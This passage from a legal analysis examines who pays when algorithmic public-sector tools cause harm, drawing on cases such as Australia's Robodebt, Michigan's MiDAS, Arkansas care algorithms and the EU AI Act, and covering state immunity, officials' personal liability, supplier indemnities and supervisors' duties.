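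The appeals court therefore never decided whether the score had caused the death, which would have been difficult to prove. In New Jersey, a judge decides whether to release someone and can depart from the tool's recommendation by explaining why. Rodgers would have had to prove that a better tool would have led the judge to detain Black. She could not have sued the judge for damages either, because judges are immune when they decide cases.

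A claim against the state under federal law would probably have failed too. In *Martinez v. California* (1980), a man on parole murdered a 15-year-old girl five months after his release. The US Supreme Court held that her death was too remote a consequence of the officials' decision to release him. In 1989 it held that the Constitution does not generally oblige the state to protect people from private violence. Spanish law requires the police to provide that protection, and this difference probably matters more than any feature of the two tools.

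### Immunity from claims for money

In the United States, sovereign immunity can block even a good claim, because people cannot sue a state or the federal government for money unless it consents. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that a state is not a "person" under Section 1983, so Bauserman needed a right to damages under Michigan's constitution. Cities and counties lack this immunity, but under Section 1983 they pay only if their own policy or custom caused the violation.

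Federal agencies are better protected. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), the government had wrongly stopped people's disability benefits. They had since recovered the benefits and sought further damages. The Supreme Court refused because Congress had created an appeals system and had not included such damages. The claims resembled Bauserman's, but the result was the opposite. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) contrasts the Michigan ruling with *Egbert v. Boule*, decided the month before, which left almost no room for new damages claims based directly on the US Constitution.

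The Federal Tort Claims Act has an exception for discretionary functions, which courts apply in two steps. They ask whether the official had a choice and, if so, whether it was the kind of choice that involves policy. If a rule specified exactly what the official had to do, the official had no choice and the exception does not apply.

The choice of a fraud tool will usually qualify for the exception, but an agency has a weaker defence if it skipped a test that its own rules required. A claimant could argue that the White House memorandum on "high-impact" AI contains such rules, since it requires an impact assessment. But the Act covers only conduct for which a private person would be liable under state law, and private people do not suspend public benefits. A caseworker's failure to check a date of birth may therefore fall outside the Act even if it involves no policy choice.

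### Does the agency owe a duty of care?

Britain abolished the Crown's general immunity from tort claims in 1947, and a claimant's main obstacle is now showing that the public body owed them a duty of care. English courts distinguish between causing harm and failing to prevent it. In *Robinson* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held the police liable to an elderly woman who was hurt when officers struggled with a suspect in the street and they all fell on her. People usually have no claim if officers merely fail to protect them from a suspect.

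Suspending a benefit falls on the claimant's side of that line, because the agency makes her situation worse. But her loss is usually only financial. Negligence law readily compensates physical injury but rarely covers purely financial loss, unless the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's finances. Parliament has also provided an appeals system, which courts tend to treat as a reason not to impose a duty of care. For such reasons, the Court of Appeal held in *Rowley* (2007) that the agency responsible for child maintenance owed no duty of care to a mother and her children over its handling of their case.

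Qian (2026), in *Challenging a 'Hurt First, Fix Later' Algorithmic System*, argues that courts should recognise a duty of care in the use of welfare algorithms. Qian starts from *Dorset Yacht* (1970), in which three officers went to bed, leaving young offenders unsupervised, and the boys damaged a yacht. The House of Lords distinguished the policy of giving offenders some freedom from the careless way the officers carried it out. On this reasoning, deciding to use a fraud-detection tool is policy, while processing a claimant's data and acting on the result are operations that call for reasonable care.

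Qian uses *Dutton* (1972) to extend the duty to the design of the software. In that case, a council inspector had carelessly approved the foundations of a house, and Lord Denning held that the council's extensive control over building work carried a duty to use that control carefully. Qian argues that an agency has at least as much control over a benefits system, and that a design fault can affect millions of people at once.

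The argument is attractive because it applies to the manager who put an untested tool into service as well as to the caseworker. It would also matter in practice. According to figures Qian cites from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the British benefits department wrongly flagged more than 200,000 people for possible fraud or error.

Qian's argument is weakest in its reliance on *Dutton*. In 1990 the House of Lords overruled that decision on the recovery of purely financial loss, the main loss most benefit claimants suffer. Courts now also rely much less on the distinction between policy and operations. Qian acknowledges both problems but replies that the old reasoning is still useful for a new situation. A lower court could do little with that reply, though the UK Supreme Court could make use of it.

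The claimants in Australia's Robodebt class action argued that the government had been negligent. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement in 2021, condemned the government's conduct but doubted that the claimants could establish a duty of care. They had a stronger claim for the return of money the government had taken without a legal basis. The scheme's repayments, cancelled debts and settlements have since totalled A$2.4 billion, according to Carney (2026) in *Australian Social Services Scandals*.

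In Europe, data protection law lets people claim compensation from a public body without showing that it owed them a duty of care. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles them to compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach of the regulation, and public bodies have to pay it even in countries that exempt them from fines. The CJEU has held that claimants must show actual damage, but that it need not be serious. The UK has kept a similar right. If the agency mixed the woman's records with a stranger's, it probably breached its duty to keep her data accurate, and she could claim for her losses. The agency would avoid liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for what happened.

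### When a person stood between the tool and the harm

An agency may argue that its caseworker, not its software, caused the loss. This rarely helps, because the agency is usually vicariously liable for the caseworker's carelessness too. The argument is much stronger when the person who made the decision does not work for the agency, as with the judges in Seville and New Jersey.

The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the wrong. Judge Scott Horne said he would have given Eric Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS, which would also have been a strong defence to a damages claim. Similarly, if a careful caseworker would have suspended the woman's benefit because of the payment records alone, the faulty score did not cause her loss, though the errors in those records may have. A caseworker who spent ten seconds on the file cannot plausibly claim to have had a reason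 other than the score.

A public body can still be the legal cause of harm even where somebody else made the final decision. Courts often hold the first wrongdoer responsible if the second person's reaction was foreseeable. For example, an agency that gives a judge a risk score expects the judge to use it, and a police force that supplies a false match to another force can expect that force to arrest the suspect.

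Cases are hardest when nobody can know what would have happened if the public body had acted properly. Molina Sánchez proposes that Spanish courts compensate the lost chance of avoiding the harm. Suppose the evidence suggests that proper protection would have prevented 40 out of 100 similar killings. The victim's family would get nothing under the ordinary English test, which requires proof that protection would more likely than not have prevented the death. If the figure were 60 out of 100, the family would get full compensation. Under the proposal, it would get 40% of that amount in the first case and 60% in the second.

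VioGén makes it more practical to compensate for a lost chance, because studies of the system could supply the percentages. These would still be rough, because the women whom the police classify as high-risk also receive more protection. If few of them are attacked, the protection may have worked or the risk may have been overstated. English law generally rejects claims for a lost chance in injury cases, as the House of Lords confirmed in 2005 in a case about a late cancer diagnosis.

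### Can the agency recover the money from its supplier?

An agency that has paid compensation for a tool's errors may want its supplier to reimburse it. The simplest basis is an indemnity, a promise in the contract to cover certain losses. Suppliers usually limit the total they will cover and often exclude indirect losses. They can also blame the agency for supplying bad data or choosing the threshold. Where the contract requires the agency's staff to review every output, the agency could lose its claim if its logs record mostly ten-second approvals.

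A government can win damages from a contractor, but the people harmed may receive none of the money. In 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to modernise how the state decided welfare claims. It ended the contract in 2009 after complaints about delays and mistakes. After years of litigation, the courts awarded the state about $128 million for breach of contract, or about $78 million after subtracting what it still owed IBM. The award covered the state's own costs, not the losses of people who had wrongly gone without benefits.

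If no contract term requires the supplier to share the compensation, the agency can ask a court to order a contribution. In England, the court can do this only if the supplier is also liable to the injured person for the same damage. A company that sold software to the agency probably owes no duty to a claimant it has never dealt with, particularly for financial loss, so the agency should agree the supplier's share in the contract before it buys the tool.

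Product liability could let the injured person sue the supplier directly without proving carelessness. *Rodgers* is an obstacle in parts of the United States. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed, insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. A benefits claimant could likewise argue that matching the wrong records is a defect in how the software works.

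The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles part of this question by expressly treating software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to earlier ones. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

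Under the directive, someone else's act or omission does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, even if it contributed to the damage. If a defective tool and a careless official together cause an injury, the victim can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover a share from the agency.

But the woman with the suspended benefit would gain little from these rules. They cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not discrimination or financial loss alone. She could not claim for her rent arrears, though she might be able to claim if the suspension caused depression that a doctor had diagnosed. The family of a woman killed after a commercial tool had underestimated her risk would have a better case.

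The supplier in that case would probably borrow an argument from *Rodgers*. The directive excludes mere information, and in 2021 the CJEU held that a column with harmful advice about grated horseradish did not make the newspaper a defective product. A risk score is information too, but software produces it for a particular person, and a fault in the software can make it wrong. It would be odd to call the software a product but exclude its only output.

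Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the agency cannot use it to recover its own losses. In 2025 the European Commission also withdrew a companion proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims over AI. When a benefit is wrongly suspended, the claimant will have to seek compensation from the agency, which will usually have to rely on its contract with the supplier to recover the money.

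## When is an official personally liable?

When a public body pays compensation, the money comes from taxpayers, and the officials who designed or ran the tool usually pay nothing. People can sue individual officials, but most such claims depend on what the official knew. Robodebt, the Australian benefits scheme, is the best case for studying this because a royal commission published thousands of documents, including the warnings officials had received.

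### How averaging invented income

Between about July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's human services department checked the income benefit recipients had reported against tax office records. Benefits depend on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period, so the department spread that total evenly over the fortnights.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the next 13 with no other income. She reports all of this correctly. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software calculates that she had A$13,000 in undeclared earnings while on benefits. If her benefit falls by 40 cents for each dollar she earns (a simplified figure), she appears to owe A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in total, when she actually owes nothing.

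Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes, but the wrong one for people with casual, seasonal or interrupted work, who are also likely to need benefits for part of the year. Michigan's investigators made the same mistake with quarterly wages.

The department asked people to explain the difference and issued a debt to anyone who did not send enough information. It then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

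### The warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised officials that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A policy adviser warned that the resulting debts might be wrong.

In February 2015, a briefing told ministers that the social services department thought the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed the briefing on 20 February. By 3 March, the draft Cabinet proposal stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. Cabinet approved the scheme without the new legislation.

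Many people who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal won, because its members repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. Terry Carney, the law professor mentioned earlier, made several of these rulings in 2017. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed.

The royal commission concluded that it was apparent by early 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. The department kept the scheme going until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken.

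### Two settlements

The class action began that month. In June 2021, Justice Murphy approved the first settlement, for about A$112 million, before the public knew much about the warnings.

In September 2024 two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement, arguing that new evidence from the royal commission's documents supported a claim for misfeasance in public office. The government agreed to settle again before the court heard the appeal.

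On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the earlier orders and approved a further payment of up to A$548.5 million. This includes up to A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs, and up to A$60 million for running the scheme. A company that had helped fund the appeal receives A$35 million of the compensation.

About 116,000 people had registered. Those who had repaid an unlawful debt can choose a fixed A$1,750 without further proof. People who suffered more can ask for an individual assessment, in which compensation for psychiatric illness is capped at A$50,000 but aggravated damages are not capped. The settlement also covers some people who became psychiatrically ill after a partner or relative died, if the debt contributed to the death.

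No official has to contribute to any of this. The claimants sued only the Commonwealth, which is the legal name for Australia's federal government.

### Misfeasance in public office

The new claim was about individual officials even though none of them was a defendant. Beach lists four elements that a claimant must prove:

- An official did something beyond their legal power.
- The official was purporting to carry out public duties.
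- The official knew the act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and intended to harm the claimant, knew that harm was likely, or consciously disregarded the risk.
- The act caused the claimant damage.

The government had already accepted that it could not properly base a debt on averaging alone, so the hardest question would have been what each official knew. The claim concerned five senior posts. Four were in the human services department, namely the secretary (its most senior civil servant), a deputy secretary, the general manager for business integrity, and the chief counsel. The fifth was a deputy secretary in the social services department.

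It is hard to prove that an official had the knowledge misfeasance requires, as the High Court of Australia showed in *Northern Territory v Mengel* (1995). Stock inspectors who suspected disease had stopped a family from moving cattle, but the inspectors had no legal power to do so. The family lost money but could not establish misfeasance, because the inspectors had believed they had the power and it was not enough that they should have known otherwise.

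An official who honestly thought averaging was lawful would therefore have a good defence, even if the belief was careless. That defence was more plausible in 2015, when some officials were telling colleagues that no new legislation was necessary. Beach thought the claim was stronger from 2017 onwards, when the problems were well known inside government.

The claimants also had to connect the officials' conduct to the Commonwealth, and one of the two ways to do this was vicarious liability. The officials were running a government programme that raised money for the government, and Beach saw no basis for arguing that they had acted outside their jobs, even though a government might object that nobody employs an official to break the law knowingly.

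The alternative was to argue agency, meaning that the officials acted on the government's behalf. If the government authorised their conduct, or approved it afterwards, their acts count as its own. This argument is harder to make for 2015, because someone can normally approve an act only if they know the important facts, and the proposal that went to Cabinet concealed the averaging. It is easier to make for 2017, when the human services minister, Alan Tudge, was directly engaged with the scheme. Beach thought it would have been "smooth sailing" to make the Commonwealth liable if the claimants could first prove misfeasance.

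No court has found that any of these officials committed misfeasance. Beach was deciding whether the settlement was fair and reasonable, and he relied partly on a royal commission report that he described as hearsay and opinion. The officials were not parties and had no trial at which to answer the allegations. Beach severely criticised the scheme, and his remarks on the 2017 evidence may encourage similar claims.

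An official who loses such a case may not have to pay personally. The Australian government's policy is normally to cover employees who acted reasonably and responsibly. Someone who knowingly broke the law would have trouble meeting that condition, so an official found liable for misfeasance could have to pay personally, while one found liable for negligence usually would not.

### Corruption findings

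The royal commission had also referred six people, in a sealed chapter, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), a federal investigator. The NACC first decided not to investigate, but reconsidered after its watchdog criticised how the NACC's head had handled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 it published its findings that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not.

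The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that Mark Withnell, a senior official in the human services department, always knew averaging would be central to the scheme but told two social services officials that it would not be used. This was dishonest performance of his duties. The investigator was not satisfied that he had also meant to mislead the Cabinet committee that considered the scheme, because colleagues might by then have convinced him that no legislation was necessary.

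An honest mistake about the law did not excuse Withnell for misleading colleagues who were trying to find out how the scheme worked. It would have cleared him if the question had been whether he knew the scheme was unlawful.

Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary in the social services department, misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017 during its investigation of Robodebt. When the Ombudsman asked for documents, Wilson left the 2014 legal advice out of one response. In the next, she suggested that the advice concerned a different proposal and that later changes had removed the need for legislation. The Commission found that she knew this was misleading.

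The Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. Its power to make people answer questions helped to establish what had happened, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against the people who gave them in a criminal trial. Withnell's most important admissions, including that he had always known about the averaging, came from his evidence to the Commission. Without those admissions and similar ones by Wilson, the evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

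The Commission made no corruption finding against any minister. The royal commission had criticised Morrison because he knew his department had advised that the law must change, but did not ask why the later proposal stated the opposite. It wrote that he "chose not to inquire" and that Cabinet was misled as a result. Morrison has rejected the royal commission's criticisms. The findings against Withnell and Wilson both depended on an intention to mislead, and failing to ask an obvious question is not in itself dishonest.

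The Australian Government's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* says the royal commissioner kept the chapter sealed to protect possible civil and criminal cases. Ministers promised to present the chapter to Parliament now that the investigations were over.

### Workplace discipline

The public service's disciplinary process covered a wider range of conduct. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. They included Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, both former heads of the human services department. The code requires staff to act with care and diligence as well as honestly, so investigators could find a breach without proving that anyone had lied or known the scheme was unlawful.

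The penalties for officials who still worked for the government were reprimands, fines or demotions, and nobody was dismissed. The government could not impose these penalties on people who had already left, including both former secretaries. Discipline covers carelessness better than the tort of misfeasance does, but officials can avoid most of its consequences by leaving the government, and the people harmed receive no compensation from it.

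### Qualified immunity in Michigan

American claimants have a stronger reason to sue individual officials, because Section 1983 does not allow damages claims against a state itself. In the *Cahoo* litigation, claimants sued 19 staff of Michigan's unemployment agency and three contractors over the MiDAS fraud-detection system.

Qualified immunity protected the staff unless they had violated a clearly established right. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, considered the claim before either side had gathered much evidence. It therefore had to assume that the allegations were true, including that the software found people guilty of fraud without human involvement and that the agency then immediately ended their right to benefits.

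The staff lost on those facts. Since 1970 the Supreme Court has required agencies to offer a hearing before they stop welfare payments, and the judges held that any reasonable official would have known this. Although a computer had ended the benefits, officials could not gain immunity by using new technology to do what earlier rulings already forbade.

Four years later the evidence looked different. The trial judge had refused to let the claimants sue as a class and had dismissed the claims against every agency employee except Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in 2014, and Stephen Geskey, who ran its policy group. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused the two officials immunity in 2021, partly because the agency's questionnaires did not tell people that they were accused of fraud.

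In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one. The four remaining claimants had already stopped receiving benefits when the software generated the accusations against them. The agency had sent or posted notices giving them 30 days to object, and it took their money only months or years later. Chief Judge Sutton found no earlier case showing that such notices were inadequate in that situation, so the two supervisors had immunity. He added that he would have reached the same result if staff had done everything themselves.

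Judge Batchelder dissented. She thought the claimants had lost their rights when the agency declared them guilty, not when it collected the money. She also thought a jury could decide that the two supervisors had knowingly broken the law. In her view, they were using their own incompetence as an excuse.

Sutton was right that someone who can still appeal is in a different position from someone whose income has just stopped. But the majority declined to decide whether the notices were constitutional. American courts may skip that question because a claim fails if the right was not clearly established. Skipping it leaves the law as unclear as before, however, so a supervisor who approves similar notices next year can ask for immunity on the same ground.

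The majority agreed that MiDAS made little sense. Fraud depends on a person's intent, and Sutton saw no reason to let a program decide that. But the appeal concerned only the questionnaires and notices, because the trial judge had not held either supervisor responsible for letting the software decide cases. Under Section 1983, each official is liable only for their own conduct, and the claimants could not connect the two supervisors to many of the system's faults.

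### Care hours in Arkansas

Officials in Arkansas did worse, at least at the start of their case. Nurses at the state's human services department had decided how much home care disabled people received. In 2016 the department switched to an algorithm, and almost half the people in the programme lost some of their care. A federal judge ruled that the department's letters did not properly explain the cuts.

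The department replaced the algorithm in 2019. A contractor's nurse visited each person and asked a set of questions, and the new software used the answers to assign a tier. Ginger Elder lost all her care, while Jacquelyn Dearmore and Benjamin Taylor had theirs reduced. The rules allowed people to keep their care until they had a hearing, and all three asked to do so. The department cut it anyway and later called this a mistake. Elder went without care for about two months and the others for about three.

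The three sued the department's director, its chief counsel and other senior staff. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to dismiss the personal claims against these officials. It held that Dearmore had a clearly established right to a proper explanation, mainly because the earlier ruling concerned the same programme and the same department. The court also cited decisions from other states, including an earlier ruling in the Idaho care budget case.

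The officials argued that they had not handled these files themselves. The court replied that a senior official can be liable for helping to create, apply or interpret an unlawful policy. According to the complaint, each official knew that the system had previously cut people's care too early, helped to develop or approve the new process, and did not fix the problem. The ruling let the lawsuit continue without deciding whether the allegations were true, and the judges said the officials might still prove they deserved immunity.

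The results in Michigan and Arkansas differ partly because of timing. The Arkansas officials lost before either side had to prove anything, as Michigan's officials had in 2019. The Arkansas claimants were also still receiving the care they stood to lose, and a judge had already told the department what was wrong with its letters.

If the woman with the fraud score of 87 lived in an American state, her case would be closer to the Arkansas claimants', because she was living on her benefit when it stopped. She might not need an earlier ruling about fraud scores, because the right to a hearing before losing welfare payments is more than 50 years old. Finding the right defendant would be harder. The caseworker suspended the benefit, but someone more senior probably decided that the agency would suspend benefits before hearing from claimants.

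If a claimant wins a case against an American official, the official will probably not pay personally. The law professor Joanna Schwartz found in 2014 that police officers had personally paid only 0.02% of the money that claimants recovered in a sample of civil rights cases. Their employers paid almost all the rest. The share may differ for other officials, but a judgment against an American official often makes the agency pay indirectly.

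### Judges

Judges have stronger protection. In the United States they are absolutely immune from damages for their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly have no jurisdiction. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied this rule to an Indiana judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing. In 2025 the High Court of Australia confirmed a similarly broad immunity for judges of lower courts.

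Judges have absolute immunity for their judicial decisions, so a judge who copies a risk score into a bail decision without thinking about it risks an appeal but not a damages claim. The justification is that judges could not decide freely if the loser in every case could sue them. American courts extend this immunity to agency hearing officers who do much the same work as judges. If a hearing officer and a caseworker rely on the same faulty score, only the caseworker could have to pay damages.

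### The UK's Public Office (Accountability) Bill

A bill before the UK Parliament would impose criminal penalties for concealment. Campaigners call it the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster in which 97 people died. Police later gave false accounts of what happened. Andy Burnham, now prime minister, introduced an earlier version of the bill as a backbencher, but it lapsed at the 2017 election.

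The current bill would require public bodies and officials to tell inquiries and inquests what they know without waiting to be asked. An official who breached this duty of candour could be prosecuted. The Ministry of Justice explains that the duty would not automatically cover every investigation, though ministers could extend it. The duty might therefore not apply to an official who withheld legal advice from an ombudsman, as Wilson did in Australia.

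The bill would also make it a crime for an official to mislead the public, intentionally or recklessly, if the official knows or ought to know that doing so is seriously improper. Suppose a department announces that a trained person reviews every fraud score, but the official responsible for the statement knows that caseworkers approve the scores without reading them. Prosecutors could argue that this is an offence, though they would have to convince a court that it was serious enough. The official could not avoid liability simply by failing to see how improper the statement was, because the test includes what the official ought to know.

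Two offences would replace misconduct in public office. One covers seriously improper acts, and the other covers breaches of a duty to prevent death or serious injury. Carelessly suspending someone's benefits would rarely fit either offence. The second could be more relevant to a police officer who ignores a tool's warning that someone is in danger.

*Duty of candour* (Markson, 2026) reports that MPs approved the Public Office (Accountability) Bill in July 2026, after a long dispute over how the duty of candour should apply to the intelligence services. *The Hillsborough Bill* (Alton, 2026) reports that it passed its second reading in the House of Lords in early September. The UK Parliament's page for the bill still showed it in the Lords on 26 November, so it was not yet law.

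### Why carelessness rarely leads to personal liability

Officials in these cases faced more legal risk for hiding what they knew about a tool than for trusting it too much. The Australian corruption findings concerned lies to colleagues and an ombudsman. The Arkansas claim survived partly because the officials allegedly knew about the earlier problems. The Michigan supervisors avoided liability because earlier rulings had not made it clear enough that their conduct was unlawful.

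Some of this follows from the powers of the bodies involved. An anti-corruption commission looks for dishonesty, so it could not have punished anyone merely for failing to test a system. There are also few cases, and most ended in settlements or preliminary rulings. Still, the rules on misfeasance and qualified immunity both protect officials who make honest mistakes, whether or not they used a tool.

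There is a good argument for protecting officials from personal liability for ordinary carelessness. If they were liable, the easiest person to sue would be the caseworker whose name is on the file. Officials might also refuse to make necessary decisions, or approve every application to avoid being sued. The agency can compensate the people harmed more reliably than its staff can.

But the same rule can reward senior officials for not finding out whether a scheme is lawful. A manager who asks for legal advice and learns that a scheme is unlawful risks personal liability if it continues, while one who never asks can truthfully say that nobody raised a problem. Liability for recklessness only partly solves this, because it covers an official who sees a serious risk and ignores it, but not one who never thinks about the law.

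A specific duty to check would make it harder for an official to claim an honest mistake. If the rules require a manager to obtain legal advice and test a tool before using it, a manager who skips either step can hardly claim not to know that it was missing. Skipping a step does not, however, prove that the manager knew the tool's results were unlawful.

Records made while a tool is in use can also help show that an official was reckless. Suppose an audit shows that most of the fraud flags caseworkers upheld were wrong. Before the audit, the official in charge may have been only careless. If that official reads the results and lets the suspensions continue, a claimant has much better evidence of recklessness. If the official also removes the audit from the papers sent to an ombudsman, an investigator may be able to find misconduct without deciding whether the tool was lawful.

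## What do supervisors owe when their staff rely on software?

The person in charge of a decision-support tool rarely opens individual files. In the hypothetical benefits case, the supervisor set the staff's daily quota and told them to treat any score above 80 as suspect, and a caseworker then suspended the woman's benefit. A supervisor's liability usually depends on their own conduct, such as how they instructed and trained staff and responded to warnings, so they are not legally liable for every mistake a caseworker makes.

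### When is an American supervisor liable?

Federal agents arrested Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man living in New York, after the attacks of September 2001 and held him in a maximum-security unit. He alleged that they had singled him out because of his race, religion or nationality, and sued officials including John Ashcroft, the attorney general, and Robert Mueller, the head of the FBI. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Ashcroft and Mueller, holding that officials are liable only for their own misconduct. Because Iqbal alleged discrimination, he had to show that the two men themselves had meant to discriminate, not just that they knew what their subordinates were doing and let it continue.

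Justice Souter objected in his dissent that this abolished supervisory liability altogether. Some lower courts have read the ruling more narrowly, holding that the required state of mind depends on the right at stake. In 2011 the federal appeals court for the western states let a prisoner sue the Los Angeles County sheriff, who had allegedly known about violence in his jails and done nothing. The court held that "deliberate indifference", meaning disregard of a known serious risk, was enough for the right at stake in that case.

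If a county benefits agency adopts a fraud-detection tool, trains nobody to use it and never counts its errors, a supervisor who only manages the caseworkers is probably not liable. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that carelessness alone does not violate due process, so forgetting to arrange training would rarely be enough for liability. A discrimination claim would probably also fail if the supervisor knew that the tool flagged one ethnic group more often but kept it only to save money.

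The woman has a stronger claim if the supervisor told staff to suspend benefits as soon as a score passed 80, before claimants could respond. That instruction is the supervisor's own act, and it denies people the hearing that American law has long required. The Arkansas officials faced a similar claim over a process they had allegedly helped to design.

### When does the local government pay?

In *Monell* (1978), the Supreme Court held that people can sue a local government under Section 1983 for its own policy or custom, but that the government is not vicariously liable merely because it employs the person who violated their rights. The case challenged a New York City rule that forced pregnant employees to take unpaid leave before they medically needed it. A written rule to suspend everyone the software scores above 80 would also be a policy, and an unwritten habit could count as a custom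 if it is widespread and lasting.

A failure to train staff can also count as a policy. Police in Canton, Ohio, arrested Geraldine Harris, and nobody called a doctor when she slumped to the floor at the station. Shift commanders decided whether prisoners needed medical care but had no special training for it. In *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a city is liable for poor training only if it was deliberately indifferent to people's rights and the gap in training caused the violation. The Court gave the example of a city that arms its officers knowing they will have to arrest fleeing suspects. Those officers obviously need training in when to shoot.

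A claimant without such an obvious case normally has to prove a pattern of similar violations. John Thompson spent 18 years in prison, 14 of them on death row, after prosecutors in New Orleans withheld a laboratory report that could have helped him. A jury awarded him $14 million, but the Supreme Court overturned the award 5–4 in *Connick v. Thompson* (2011). Thompson had not shown a pattern, and the majority thought prosecutors did not obviously need more training because they had been to law school.

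A police force that gives its officers face recognition without training resembles a city that arms its officers without teaching them when they may shoot. The force knows that officers will act on the matches, and neither a law degree nor ordinary police work teaches anyone what a similarity score means. The force's lawyers would reply that any sensible officer checks a suspect's identity, so one wrongful arrest shows only that one officer used poor judgment. That reply is weaker if the software showed the officer a "100% match" and the officer had never heard that such a match could be wrong.

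The lack of error monitoring can help the city. If nobody records false matches, a claimant will struggle to prove a pattern and will have to gather evidence of one from complaints, lawsuits and press reports. Killinger is attempting something like this in Reno, where he alleges thousands of unlawful arrests. A force that records its errors creates evidence against itself only if it then leaves the training unchanged.

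Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, so a claimant who loses against an officer because the right was not clearly established might still win against the city. But some federal appeals courts have held that a city can't be deliberately indifferent to a right that no court had yet clearly recognised. In those courts, the first people harmed by a new tool may have no failure-to-train claim.

### Does the Carltona principle cover software?

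British public law treats an official's decision as the minister's own. During the Second World War, an official requisitioned a factory belonging to a food company, Carltona Ltd, which complained that the responsible minister had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal ruled against the company in 1943. Lord Greene explained that ministers have far too many functions to perform them all in person. The minister answers to Parliament for the official's decision, and also for choosing an official too junior to do the work competently.

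A minister is not automatically liable for the negligence of staff. In 1906, a court held that the Postmaster General was not liable for the negligence of post office workers, because he and they all worked for the Crown. Under the Police Act 1996, by contrast, a chief constable is liable for wrongs that officers commit in the course of their duties, but the damages come from the police fund.

Whether *Carltona* applies to software depends on which of Lord Greene's reasons matters more. A department may have to decide millions of claims, which is a stronger argument from necessity than the government had in 1943, and a minister can answer to Parliament for a computer as well as for a clerk. But necessity alone would allow a department to automate any type of decision that was too numerous for its staff to handle. The principle also assumes that the minister can choose someone competent who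 will think about the case. Parliament does not seem to have relied on *Carltona* for computers, since it expressly provided for them in the Social Security Act 1998.

The courts do not apply the principle even to every human. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. A junior minister had made the order to detain him, but the statute required the Secretary of State to decide personally.

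The safer view is that *Carltona* covers an official who uses a tool, but not the tool itself, so a department should be able to name the official who decided each case. If the caseworker copied the score without thinking, the department can name someone who was authorised to decide but exercised no judgment. The supervisor who set the threshold did exercise judgment, but only about scores in general. If the department argues that the threshold was the real decision, it invites the complaint that it applied a rigid rule.

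### What the EU AI Act asks of managers

The EU's AI Act is more specific about what a manager must organise. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The supplier must design the system so that those people can understand its limits, resist automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These duties do not apply to listed uses such as benefits until December 2027, and they bind the organisation, not the manager personally.

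An agency can give someone formal authority over a decision without giving them the power to change it. The acting chair of the US humanities agency formally approved the grant terminations but could not overrule the two men who chose them. A caseworker who needs a supervisor's permission to reject a score, but not to accept it, has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The Act does not define "support", but an agency that allows staff only ten seconds per file would struggle to argue that it supports them.

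The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider this requirement disproportionate. In Detroit, two analysts and a manager agreed on the wrong woman, Porcha Woodruff, so a second check adds little if the reviewer only compares the same two photographs.

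Managers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must suspend it and inform the supplier and the regulator. The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is often too short for a court case, so a sensible agency keeps them for at least as long as someone can challenge the decision.

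### Police reports that software drafts

Software can now draft police reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), analysing an early version of SB 524, described the attraction as saved time, with the officer reviewing and finalising the draft. The governor signed the bill on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*.
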